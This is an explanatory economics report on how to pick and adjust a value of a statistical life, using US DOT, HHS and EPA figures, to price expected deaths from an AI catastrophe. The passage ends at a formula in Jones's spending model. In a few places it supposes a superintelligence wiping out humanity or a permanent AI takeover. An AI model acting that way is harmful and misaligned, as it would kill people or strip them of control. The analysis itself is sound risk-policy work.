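# Choosing and adjusting the value of a statistical life for AI catastrophes that could kill billions

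## What the value of a statistical life measures, and how it enters an AI catastrophe calculation

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death, expressed per expected death avoided. Government agencies use it in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's benefits and costs in money. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* traces the US practice to 1981, when President Reagan required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Lives saved often make up most of the benefits. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* cites a review of 115 major US regulations in which lower mortality risk accounted for 70 percent of all benefits. Economists and philosophers now also use the VSL to estimate how much it is worth paying to lower the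 chance that advanced AI kills most or all of humanity.

A small case shows how the figure works. Suppose 10,000 people each run an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay at most $1,000 to be rid of it. That maximum is their willingness to pay (WTP): the most a person would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and with the risk gone, one fewer of them should die this year on average. The group's VSL is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's WTP by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer, since $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 is also $10 million. (The amount is realistic: DOT, the US Department of Transportation, uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.)

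Each of the 10,000 people is paying for the same small reduction in risk, without knowing which of them would have died, so none of them has put a price on a life. The economist Alan Krupnick, in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, likewise describes the VSL as what a slightly lower chance of dying is worth to someone. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death probably does not have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death, and has not agreed to die in exchange for that sum. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency warns that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency thought the name misleading enough to propose another, the "value of mortality risk reduction", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of dying.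 A VSL of $10 million is equivalent to $10 on that scale, which sounds much less like the price of a life.

### Where the estimates come from

Revealed preference means inferring how people trade money against risk from what they do, and much of the evidence comes from jobs. Dangerous work has to pay more than safe work that is otherwise alike, so researchers compare the wages of workers who face different fatality risks, adjust for factors such as education and experience, and convert the extra pay per unit of risk into a VSL. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of such premiums from ten countries. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) reports that US private industry had only about 4 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2019, with 0.3 in finance and insurance and 23 in agriculture,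 forestry, fishing and hunting. At a VSL of $10 million, the average worker would earn about $400 a year for the risk, which researchers have to separate from everything else that affects wages. Workers may not know their risks, but Kniesner and Viscusi cite a 1979 study in which the estimates were about the same whether the analysis used objective fatality rates alone or combined them with workers' own views of how hazardous their jobs were. Purchases of safety equipment provide a check from outside the labour market. The effect of airbags on car prices, for example, implied a VSL of $10.5 million in 2015 dollars. The main weakness of wage studies is that they leave out children and the retired and deal mostly with sudden accidents. They also cannot measure how people value reducing an extinction risk, because that risk is the same in every job.

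Stated preference studies use surveys to estimate what people would pay to reduce a risk. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a specific reduction. The OECD gives the example of an imaginary city of 10,000 people where a regulation would prevent one premature death a year. Some surveys ask for the most the respondent would pay, while others ask whether the respondent would pay a given price, which varies between groups. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in cost, size of risk, cause of death and timing, and researchers use the choices to estimate the value of each feature. Surveys can include people who have no job and cover causes of death that are not a risk of any job. But respondents don't actually pay, so their answers may not match what they would pay in practice. Researchers can at least test for consistency, since a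 respondent offered three times the risk reduction should be willing to pay nearly three times as much. A survey in Kuwait that applied this kind of test, with reductions of 1 and 3 in 10,000, produced VSLs of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to income. US agencies have historically relied more on revealed preference and European agencies on stated preference, though US agencies now use both.

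The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage change in the VSL associated with a 1 percent change in income. If the elasticity is 1, a population with 2 percent more income has a 2 percent higher VSL.

### From one expected death to a catastrophe

For an ordinary regulation, agencies estimate how many deaths it should prevent and multiply by the VSL. In an example from SAB, the Science Advisory Board that reviews EPA's methods, a fall of one in a million in the average American's yearly risk, across 310 million people, saves 310 statistical lives. A catastrophe needs two more terms, because it may never happen and because it may leave survivors:

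benefit = fall in probability × share killed × population × VSL

The first three terms multiply to the expected deaths avoided. The VSL then turns deaths into money.

The fall in probability is the chance of the catastrophe without the action minus the chance with it, in percentage points. A programme that cuts the risk by 10 percent lowers a 1 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 10 percent risk by 1 percentage point, and the second reduction is worth ten times as much in the formula. The calculation therefore needs the baseline risk as well as the percentage cut.

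The reduction in the probability of catastrophe is also the least certain of the four terms, since there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know, where each possibility for what we don't know appears in proportion to how likely the evidence makes it. An action that lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage point prevents the catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 of these worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that a ten-year package of US spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would reduce the combined risk by at least that much. They call this claim plausible but say they lack the space to defend it fully.

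In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty in the estimates. Robinson objects that omitting an uncertain benefit creates the false impression that it is zero. Her objection applies only in part to an analyst who leaves out the probability of an AI catastrophe because it is so uncertain. Researchers have decades of data on deaths from dirty air but none on deaths from an AI takeover, so the objection supports using a range of probabilities and calculating the result at both ends, but not confidence in any single probability.

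Population is the number of people whose deaths the analyst would count, either in one country or worldwide. Share killed is the fraction of those people who would die if the catastrophe happened. An analyst can multiply a worldwide share by a national population only if that country would lose the same share of its people as the world as a whole.

For a single person, the formula has only two terms. Gilson (2026) reports a version by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who asks what society would pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of one person dying. If the life is valued at $10 million, society would pay $100,000, which is more than annual US output per person (about $86,000). The risk is also a hundred times the one in the small case above, and doubts about applying a VSL to large risks begin at about this point.

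### What the scenario has to specify

Applying a VSL to an AI catastrophe requires first specifying how many people it would kill, how the risk is distributed, and how much that risk would be reduced. Shulman and Thornley consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people within a decade. They expect world population to stay below 9 billion over that period, so at least 5/9 of people would die. They assume that everyone on Earth faces the same risk, so at least 5/9 of Americans would die too. For 330 million Americans, they calculate that reducing the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point would avoid at least 181,500 expected deaths.

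That figure depends heavily on the equal-risk assumption. If 5 billion people still died but only one in five Americans did, because the United States isolated or fed itself better than most countries, the expected American deaths avoided would fall to 66,000, while the worldwide number would not change. A worldwide death toll is therefore enough for a global calculation, but a national one also requires an estimate of the country's share of the deaths.

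The VSL prices only deaths, so the analyst needs the probability of those deaths, but published probabilities often refer to a different event. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at 10 percent over the next century, and he defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A permanent AI takeover could qualify even if nobody died, while a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered. A survey of machine learning researchers has the same problem, because the median respondent gave 5 percent to an outcome defined as human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley enter Ord's 10 percent directly into their estimate of the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. That is reasonable if nearly all AI takeovers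 would kill that many, and too high if many would not.

Timing matters for two reasons. First, agencies discount future benefits. At 7 percent a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley apply, a death avoided ten years from now counts for about half as much as one avoided today. Second, the population at risk changes. About 6.5 percent of Americans alive now will die of other causes within ten years, and others will be born, so the number of deaths avoided ten years from now differs from the number avoided among people alive today.

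A catastrophe that killed mainly the old, the poor or the residents of a few large cities would need a different calculation from one that killed a cross-section of the population, even if the number of deaths were the same. EPA (2024) tells its analysts to describe the affected population fully and to note its age distribution where possible, especially when many of those affected are children. It also lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight features of a risk that shape how people perceive it. It cautions that applying a VSL from one category of risk to another may introduce bias, but offers no correction for the ordinary/catastrophic feature.

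Jones describes two AI disasters to Gilson. In one, somebody with bad intentions gets hold of the means to kill everyone, such as an AI-engineered virus. In the other, a superintelligence wipes humanity out, perhaps without malice. At their worst, both kill everyone, which settles most of the specification, since the share killed is 100% in every country and the victims are a cross-section of humanity, infants included. If a virus fell short of extinction, the share killed and the mix of victims would have to be specified, because they would depend on where the virus spread, who could shelter from it and which ages it hit hardest.

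### The running example

The running example uses the extinction scenario to start with as few assumptions as possible. In it, an action lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe killing everyone within ten years by 0.1 percentage points. This figure is an assumption, not an estimate for any actual policy. The example also leaves future benefits undiscounted and keeps populations at their present size.

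The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the U.S. population at 341.8 million on 1 July 2025. Rounding to 340 million gives 0.001 × 1 × 340 million, or about 340,000 expected deaths avoided among Americans. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations figure of 8.23 billion people for 2025, and the same multiplication with 8.2 billion gives about 8.2 million expected deaths avoided worldwide. The UN projects 8.30 billion people for July 2026, so a year's growth adds about 70,000 expected deaths avoided to the global count, an increase of less than 1 percent.

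The action reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 over the decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same reduction that the 10,000 people in the small case each paid $1,000 for. In the small case, an observer would see roughly one fewer death, but in the extinction scenario no observer would ever see 8.2 million fewer deaths, because either everyone dies in the catastrophe or no one does.

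Putting a money value on deaths from an AI catastrophe takes seven decisions: which agency's figure to start from, whether a value measured from small risks applies to such a catastrophe, how to adjust it for countries with different incomes, how to add up the results across countries, whether to count lives or years of life, whether to adjust for age, and what to change because all the deaths happen at once.

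## Choosing a base value from US agency figures

An analyst starts with a base value, which is an agency's VSL in a stated price year, and makes all adjustments from it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' regulatory analyses, issued its instructions in 2003 as Circular A-4. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular mentions academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million but does not recommend a figure. Agencies therefore choose their own. DOT uses $14.2 million and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.0 million, both in 2025 dollars. EPA uses $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars.

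### How DOT arrives at $14.2 million

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective 20 March 2026, lists values rising from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Only the 2012 value comes directly from research; DOT calculated the later ones by updating it for prices and incomes. Putnam and Coes (2021) announced in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* that the guidance document would no longer contain the later dollar values, only the method for calculating them.

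Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, explain how DOT arrived at its $9.1 million estimate. Its previous estimate, $5.8 million for 2007, rested mostly on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. By 2013 DOT distrusted those studies' data on job risks. It convened five economists, who unanimously advised it to rely only on wage studies from the previous ten years that used sound statistical methods and the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. This government census counts all US deaths at work, whereas older sources used samples, and it classifies each death by both industry and occupation.

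DOT found 15 studies that used the census and dropped six of them. Two produced estimates it considered implausibly high, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars. Two gave values for subgroups but none for the full sample, one covered only people who drive for a living, and one measured risk by occupation alone, which researchers generally regard as less accurate than measuring it by industry. DOT converted the other nine estimates to 2012 prices and incomes. They range from $7.2 million to $12.8 million, and their simple average is $9.14 million, which DOT rounded down to $9.1 million.

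The exclusions matter a good deal. Putting back the two "implausibly high" estimates would raise the average to $12.7 million. DOT did have methodological reasons to doubt them, and the author of one had acknowledged that his estimates were very high. Still, DOT dropped these two at least partly because of their results, and it dropped none for being implausibly low. The nine survivors are also less independent than they look, since W. Kip Viscusi, who sat on the advisory panel, is an author of six. (He is an author of both the studies that DOT dropped as too high, too.)

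DOT took its low and high values from one of the nine studies, in which Kniesner and colleagues suggested a range of $5.2 million to $12.9 million in 2012 dollars. The estimates from the other eight studies all fall within that range. Trottenberg and Rivkin warn analysts not to imply any known probability that the true VSL lies above or below these values, because DOT had no reliable way to calculate one. Multiplying both values by the factor used to update the central value gives roughly $8.1 million to $20.1 million in 2025 dollars.

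The update has two parts, one for prices and one for real income, meaning income after inflation:

VSL in 2025 = VSL in 2012 × (prices in 2025 ÷ prices in 2012) × (real income in 2025 ÷ real income in 2012)^elasticity

DOT measures prices with the consumer price index for urban consumers (CPI-U) and income with the inflation-adjusted median weekly earnings of wage and salary workers. It prefers the median because very high incomes would raise an average without affecting a typical traveller.

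The exponent is the income elasticity of the VSL, and DOT sets it at 1.0. Before 2013 it had used 0.55, based on Viscusi and Aldy's review. Newer studies had found much higher elasticities, including 1.44 in one and 1.5 to 1.6 in another. Trottenberg and Rivkin thought the literature too unsettled to go that far. They also doubted whether these elasticities were of the right kind. Some came from comparing richer and poorer workers at one time, while an update needs to know what happens to the VSL as a whole population gets richer. (Whether the same elasticity can carry a VSL from one country to another is a separate question.)

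From 2012 to 2025, US consumer prices rose by about 40 percent, so inflation alone takes $9.1 million to about $12.7 million. The published $14.2 million is a further 11 percent higher, which is the part due to growth in real earnings:

$9.1 million × 1.40 × 1.11 ≈ $14.2 million

With an elasticity of 1.0, the price index cancels out, because real earnings are earnings divided by prices. DOT's VSL therefore rises by the same percentage as median weekly pay in unadjusted dollars, however much of that rise is inflation.

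For deaths in future years, DOT's analysts keep the base year's prices and adjust only for expected real income growth. The 2013 guidance put that growth at 1.07 percent a year, based on Congressional Budget Office forecasts of median wages. At that rate, the VSL for 2022 would have been $9.1 million × 1.0107^10, or about $10.1 million, in 2012 dollars. The published value for 2022 is higher, at $12.5 million, mostly because it is in 2022 dollars.

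### EPA's older studies

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, relies on much older studies. It lists 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 based on labour markets and five on contingent valuation surveys. At least two of the labour market estimates are for other countries, Australia and Japan. In 2022 dollars, the estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, a far wider spread than among DOT's nine.

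EPA fitted a Weibull distribution to all 26 estimates, using a curve that cannot go below zero and can have a long upper tail. Its mean was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, or $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The choice of curve hardly affects the central value, since a plain average of the 26 is $10.65 million. The curve also gives a measure of spread, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million and 90 percent of its weight between about $1.7 million and $25 million.

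EPA uses the consumer price index to adjust this figure to the price year of each analysis, but it has not adjusted the figure for the growth in incomes since the studies were done. Its analysts may allow for income growth when valuing benefits in future years, using elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. In some analyses, EPA has treated these as the low end, peak and high end of a triangular distribution, whose mean is about 0.5. If real incomes rose 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.40 would raise the VSL by about 4 percent, while DOT's elasticity would raise it by 10 percent.

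On its web page about the VSL, last updated on 26 January 2026, EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. That figure and the $10.7 million are versions of the same $4.8 million estimate. Prices rose by about 10 percent from 2022 to 2025, so the $10.7 million is equivalent to about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars. In *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, Lubin repeats a similar figure of about $11.7 million from the New York Times.

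EPA concedes in a footnote that the studies behind its figure are "sufficiently dated and may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income." It has been considering newer research for years but has meanwhile kept the old figure because its Science Advisory Board endorsed it.

### HHS, and why the figures differ

HHS started from a 2016 literature review by Robinson and James Hammitt. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, reports that the review found suitable values between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9.0 million. HHS uses these as its low, high and central estimates. It updates them with the same price index and earnings series as DOT and an elasticity of 1.0. The updates have raised the estimates by about 55 percent since 2013, to $6.5 million, $21.3 million and $14.0 million in 2025 dollars.

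Kearsley also gives HHS's current central estimate as $14.1 million. This differs from the earlier figure because it applies to risks in 2026, when HHS expects real incomes to be slightly higher. Both figures are in 2025 dollars. A VSL therefore needs two dates, one for the prices it uses and one for the incomes it assumes.

| Agency | Price year | Central value | Range | Evidence base | Income elasticity over time |
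|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | 2025 | $14.2 million | $8.1 million to $20.1 million (scaled up from the 2012 range) | Average of 9 US wage studies, 2004–2012 | 1.0 |
| HHS | 2025 | $14.0 million | $6.5 million to $21.3 million | Midpoint of the range in a 2016 literature review | 1.0 |
| EPA | 2022 | $10.7 million (about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars) | Standard deviation of $7.2 million | 26 estimates, 1974–1991: 21 from labour markets, 5 from surveys | None for past growth; 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0 for future growth |

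The DOT and HHS figures are close because both agencies started near $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and have applied the same update since. Robinson, who co-wrote the HHS review, was also one of the five economists who advised DOT. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

EPA's figure is about $2.4 million lower than DOT's in 2025 dollars. Roughly $1.5 million of that gap comes from real income growth since 2012, which DOT included and EPA left out. If DOT had adjusted only for inflation over that period, its figure would now be about $12.7 million. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of studies and from any earlier income growth that EPA also left out. Excluding the older studies therefore made less difference to the central value than deciding whether the VSL should rise with income.

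The running example uses DOT's $14.2 million because the figure has a stated price year, is up to date for income, and comes from studies whose selection anyone can check. HHS's $14.0 million would work equally well. EPA's figure is harder to defend because EPA itself describes the evidence as dated. DOT also applies a single national value regardless of the victims' age or income or the type of risk, which makes it a convenient base for separate adjustments later. The calculation should still include both ends of DOT's range, because nine similar studies of American workers are not enough to estimate the VSL to within a few percent.

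### EPA's January 2026 decision

In a final rule on 15 January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The rule sets emission limits for new combustion turbines, many of which generate electricity. EPA (2026) estimates that its stricter limits will cost only $19.4 million over eight years, in 2024 dollars discounted at 3 percent. At DOT's 2024 value of $13.7 million, that equals the value of preventing about one and a half expected deaths. But EPA gave no dollar value for any deaths avoided, so readers cannot compare the rule's costs and benefits in dollars.

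EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). EPA said it would keep reporting the change in tons of emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to value the effects properly. It also questioned whether cleaning the air beyond the national standards brings benefits certain enough to count, and whether a rule aimed at one pollutant should get credit for reducing another.

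Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer each point for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They point out that EPA already knew how to report uncertainty. Its software calculates ranges for both the number of people affected and the money value, and the agency has formally surveyed experts on how strongly fine particles affect death rates. EPA also wrote in 2024 that the evidence points to risks with no safe threshold, so air that meets national standards can still be harmful. As for benefits from other pollutants, OMB tells agencies in its circular to count important side effects, good or bad.

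Hubbell and Krupnick's strongest point is that EPA applied its new caution about uncertainty only to the benefits. The costs in the turbine analysis are also uncertain, and EPA discussed that uncertainty in six lines without quantifying it, but it still published the costs in dollars. If uncertainty were a sufficient reason to leave a number out, EPA should have left out the costs too. Hubbell and Krupnick are less convincing when they argue that the VSL's long history of use and review shows its uncertainties are acceptable. That history shows that governments accept the VSL, but it is little evidence that a particular figure is accurate. EPA has kept its own figure for decades, although it is based on studies that EPA calls dated.

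Robinson, writing for Harvard's Salata Institute, stresses that the decision affects much more than the VSL. To value a rule's health effects, an agency has to estimate how emissions change the air people breathe and how that changes their risk of dying, and then multiply by a VSL. If EPA reports only tons of emissions, it skips all of these steps. Her example is EPA's recent national standard for fine particles. EPA's central estimates for 2032 are $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits, so the benefits could be overstated 37-fold and still roughly match the costs. Leaving the benefits out reverses that comparison, which ordinary uncertainty about their size would not do.

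None of this changed the VSL. EPA's quoted doubts are about modelling the effects of pollution, and it did not announce a new value or withdraw the old one. Its VSL web page, updated eleven days after the rule came out, still recommends the old figure. EPA has stopped multiplying deaths avoided by the VSL for two pollutants. This can have much the same effect on an air pollution analysis as a VSL of zero, but it does not affect the VSL that DOT, HHS or anyone else uses. It is therefore less accurate to say, as critics cited by Lubin did, that EPA now values a human life at zero. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers the health effects and is not putting a money value on them "at this time".

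The legal effect is also narrower than some headlines implied. Arnold & Porter explain that the Clean Air Act mostly requires EPA to set limits based on public health or available technology, without weighing costs against the dollar value of lives saved. Presidents required cost-benefit analysis by executive order, and courts do not enforce that requirement. The firm still calls the change consequential for how EPA sets its priorities.

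EPA has changed its VSL in practice before. From 2004 to 2008, its air office used the equivalent of $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, compared with the official $7.4 million, before EPA returned to a single value for the whole agency. In 2026, a different agency changed its method. On 24 February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on estimating the VSL and returned to its earlier approach, citing flaws in the supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits. DOT and HHS issued updated values in March, and HHS still names OMB's 2003 circular as its governing guidance. Researchers outside government have also continued to value the health effects of pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would forgo about $780 billion of benefits from cleaner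 air, in addition to the climate benefits.

### The US deaths in the running example

The action in the running example avoids about 340,000 expected deaths among Americans. At DOT's central value:

340,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

DOT's low value of $8.1 million gives about $2.8 trillion, and its high value of $20.1 million gives about $6.8 trillion. HHS's range is a little wider, from $2.2 trillion to $7.2 trillion. EPA's central value in 2025 dollars gives $4.0 trillion. The $4.8 trillion is $14,200 for each of 340 million Americans, or $1,420 a year for ten years.

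These totals hold the VSL at its 2025 level. If the risk were spread evenly over 2026 to 2035 and the VSL grew by 1.07 percent a year, the average VSL over the decade would be about 6 percent higher and the total would be about $5.1 trillion. An analyst who includes this growth should not also add inflation, because the total would then mix the prices of ten different years and could not be compared with a cost in 2025 dollars.

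Mistakes with the base value can change the total by more than that. Many discussions, including the worked cases earlier in this report, use a VSL of $10 million because it makes the arithmetic easy. DOT's current figure is 42 percent higher, so using $10 million puts the value of the US deaths at $3.4 trillion, which is $1.4 trillion less than DOT's figure would give. A round number is fine for explaining the method, but an actual estimate should use the current figure.

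Mixing price years is harder to spot. EPA's web page gives $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, about half of DOT's $14.2 million, but when both are in 2025 dollars, DOT's figure is only about 20 percent higher. An analyst who used the $7.4 million without adjusting it would undervalue the US deaths, at $2.5 trillion. The cost of the action also needs to be in the same year's dollars as the benefits. A programme costed in 2020 dollars would look cheaper than it is beside benefits in 2025 dollars.

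Updating for inflation but not for income is a smaller error that grows every year. An analyst who adjusted the $9.1 million in DOT's 2013 guidance only for inflation would get about $12.7 million and a US total of $4.3 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. Conversely, DOT's published $14.2 million already includes income growth up to 2025, so applying the income adjustment again from 2012 would count 13 years of growth twice.

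Valuing the harm from a partial catastrophe would also require values for injuries, because many survivors could be badly hurt. DOT values an injury as a fraction of the VSL, from 0.003 for a minor one to 0.593 for a critical one. With a VSL of $14.2 million, avoiding one expected critical injury is worth about $8.4 million. In the extinction scenario nobody survives, so the calculation includes only deaths.

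DOT's guidance also describes a way to test how much the base value matters. Dividing an action's cost by the deaths it avoids gives the VSL at which it would break even. If the action in the running example cost $1 trillion, it would break even at about $2.9 million per expected death, well below DOT's and HHS's low values. If it cost $10 trillion, it would break even at $29 million, well above their high values. The choice between the agencies' low, central and high values could therefore change whether the action's benefits exceed its cost only if it cost between about $2.2 trillion and $7.2 trillion.

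## Checking whether a small-risk figure fits a large risk

DOT's $14.2 million figure is based on workers whose risk of dying on the job is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and often less. An AI catastrophe could expose everyone to a risk of 1 or 10 percent. Multiplying $14.2 million by those risks values eliminating them at $142,000 and $1.42 million per person, and few people could pay the larger sum. An analyst therefore has to know how large a risk reduction can get before this multiplication no longer gives a realistic estimate of what people would pay.

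The VSL is a slope. If a graph shows the risk removed along the bottom and the most a person would pay up the side, the VSL is the steepness of the curve at its left-hand end, where both are close to zero. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, derives it from wages. (The slides carry the date 2023, although the paper they discuss is from 2025.) A worker who takes on more risk has to earn enough extra to be exactly as well off as before:

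(1 − risk of death) × u(wage) = constant

When the risk is close to zero, the extra pay per unit of extra risk equals u ÷ u′, where u is the worker's utility (how well off they are) while alive and u′ is the utility of one more dollar. So the VSL is high when life is good and when one more dollar matters little.

A person who pays a lot for safety has less money left, and each further dollar is harder to give up. Willingness to pay therefore rises more slowly as the risk reduction gets larger. This barely affects someone paying $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, which is why a single VSL works well across ordinary regulations.

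Critics of applying agency figures to extinction worry that each person's risk may be far larger than any that researchers have measured, and that the death of everyone may be a different kind of loss from many separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that ordinary uses of the VSL do not involve extinction, and that using it there assumes the loss of all human life equals the sum of the individual losses. Lashkari also asks whether extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Arithmetic can settle most of the worry about the size of the risk, but the second worry needs other evidence, and asteroid defence provides a little.

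### Working out what people would pay

Suppose a person consumes the same amount every year, counted as 1, and their utility is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. An extra dollar then adds four times as much utility if their consumption halves. Suppose also that the rest of their life is worth 180 years of consumption, which is roughly $10 million divided by $56,000, the US consumption per person in 2023.

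The person faces a risk p of dying at the end of the year and can remove it by giving up a share x of this year's consumption. The most they would pay is the share at which the utility they lose by consuming less equals the utility they gain from being safer:

1/(1 − x) − 1 = 180p

Rearranging gives:

x = 180p ÷ (1 + 180p)

The exact formula divides 180p, the result of simple multiplication, by 1 + 180p. At a risk of 0.01 percent, this lowers the answer from 1.8 percent of a year's consumption to 1.77 percent. At 1 percent, it lowers the answer from 180 percent, which nobody can pay out of one year's consumption, to 64 percent. At 10 percent, it lowers the answer from 1,800 percent to 95 percent.

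If the catastrophe would come at the end of a decade, people can pay for safety with a share of their consumption in each of the ten years, rather than out of a single year's consumption. Ignoring discounting and other causes of death, the formula for that share becomes 18p ÷ (1 + 18p).

| Risk removed | One year: multiplication | One year: exact | Ten years: multiplication, per year | Ten years: exact, per year |
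|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.77% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 1.77% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 18% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 180% | 64% |

For a 1 percent risk, ten yearly payments add up to about 1.5 years of consumption, which is much closer to the 1.8 years from multiplication than the 0.64 years that the person could spare from a single year. For a 10 percent risk, spreading the payments narrows the gap, but multiplication still gives 18 years of consumption when the exact total is 6.4.

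The answers also depend on the utility function, but the choice of function matters much more for large risks than for small ones. With logarithmic utility, where an extra dollar matters only twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved, a person would pay 83 percent of one year's consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, compared with 64 percent above. For a 0.01 percent risk, the two functions give 1.78 and 1.77 percent. An analyst valuing a large risk therefore has to assume how much more an extra dollar matters as people get poorer, which nobody has measured at payments of this size.

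Actions that raise the risk need a separate calculation, because the compensation people would require has no upper limit. Simple multiplication understates this compensation when the added risk is large, although it overstates what people would pay to remove a large risk. With the utility function above, a person would want 1.83 percent more consumption for one year to accept an extra 0.01 percent risk, and 22 percent more to accept an extra 0.1 percent. Once the extra risk reaches about 0.56 percent (1 in 180), no increase in that year's consumption would be enough.

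The disagreement predates the AI debate. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, takes issue with Richard Posner, a judge who had written a book on catastrophes. Posner thought that willingness to pay is not proportional to the probability of death, and conjectured that people might ask for no compensation at the smallest probabilities. The article argues that a life "does not vary in value with the probability that it will be extinguished," and returns to a flat $5 million for each person on Earth.

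Both positions fit the formula. The benefit of removing a risk, 180p, is exactly proportional to the risk, which is consistent with the article. Willingness to pay rises less than proportionally, because money becomes more valuable to people as they give more of it up. The formula doesn't explain Posner's conjecture about tiny risks, since nothing in it makes willingness to pay vanish when p is small. If he is right about how people behave, it is probably because they ignore or misjudge such risks.

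### What asteroid defence suggests

Chevalier tests the worry about extinction by working out how much the United States has paid to avoid deaths from asteroids, which can also kill everyone. NASA's DART mission, for example, deflected a harmless asteroid in 2022 as a demonstration. She puts the chance of a collision fatal to the United States, or to a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million per year without defences, and guesses that the US programme has halved it. Over ten years, that avoids about 4,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. On a generous estimate, the programme cost $3 billion, or around $0.75 million per expected death avoided. She compares this with a benchmark of $7.5 million, which is Jones's $10 million scaled down for a later catastrophe.

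The size of the risk cannot explain this tenfold gap. The programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 80,000 over a decade, which is less than the risk many workers face in a single year. For a reduction that small, multiplying it by the value of a statistical life gives almost exactly what a person would be willing to pay for it.

Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that the public cannot judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. She adds that no country keeps all the benefits of deflecting an asteroid, so each has a reason to let others pay. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of US adults thought NASA should not do asteroid defence at all. That makes indifference to extinction a less likely explanation than the others.

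The amount a country spends on safety may also be less than it was willing to spend. A country that pays $0.75 million per expected death prevented might have been willing to pay $10 million. The price can be used to infer the value placed on a life only if the United States could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes that it could have, and acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if further reductions in risk cost more. Her calculation is good evidence that governments spend less than the VSL would justify, but weak evidence that the VSL is wrong.

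### Jones's model of how much to spend

Willingness to pay sets a limit on what a risk reduction is worth, but how much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones (2025) combines the two in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the figures given earlier, which value a life at $10 million and therefore the removal of a 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person. He suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate if the risk comes once in the next ten to twenty years.

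In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. A catastrophe may kill everyone at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

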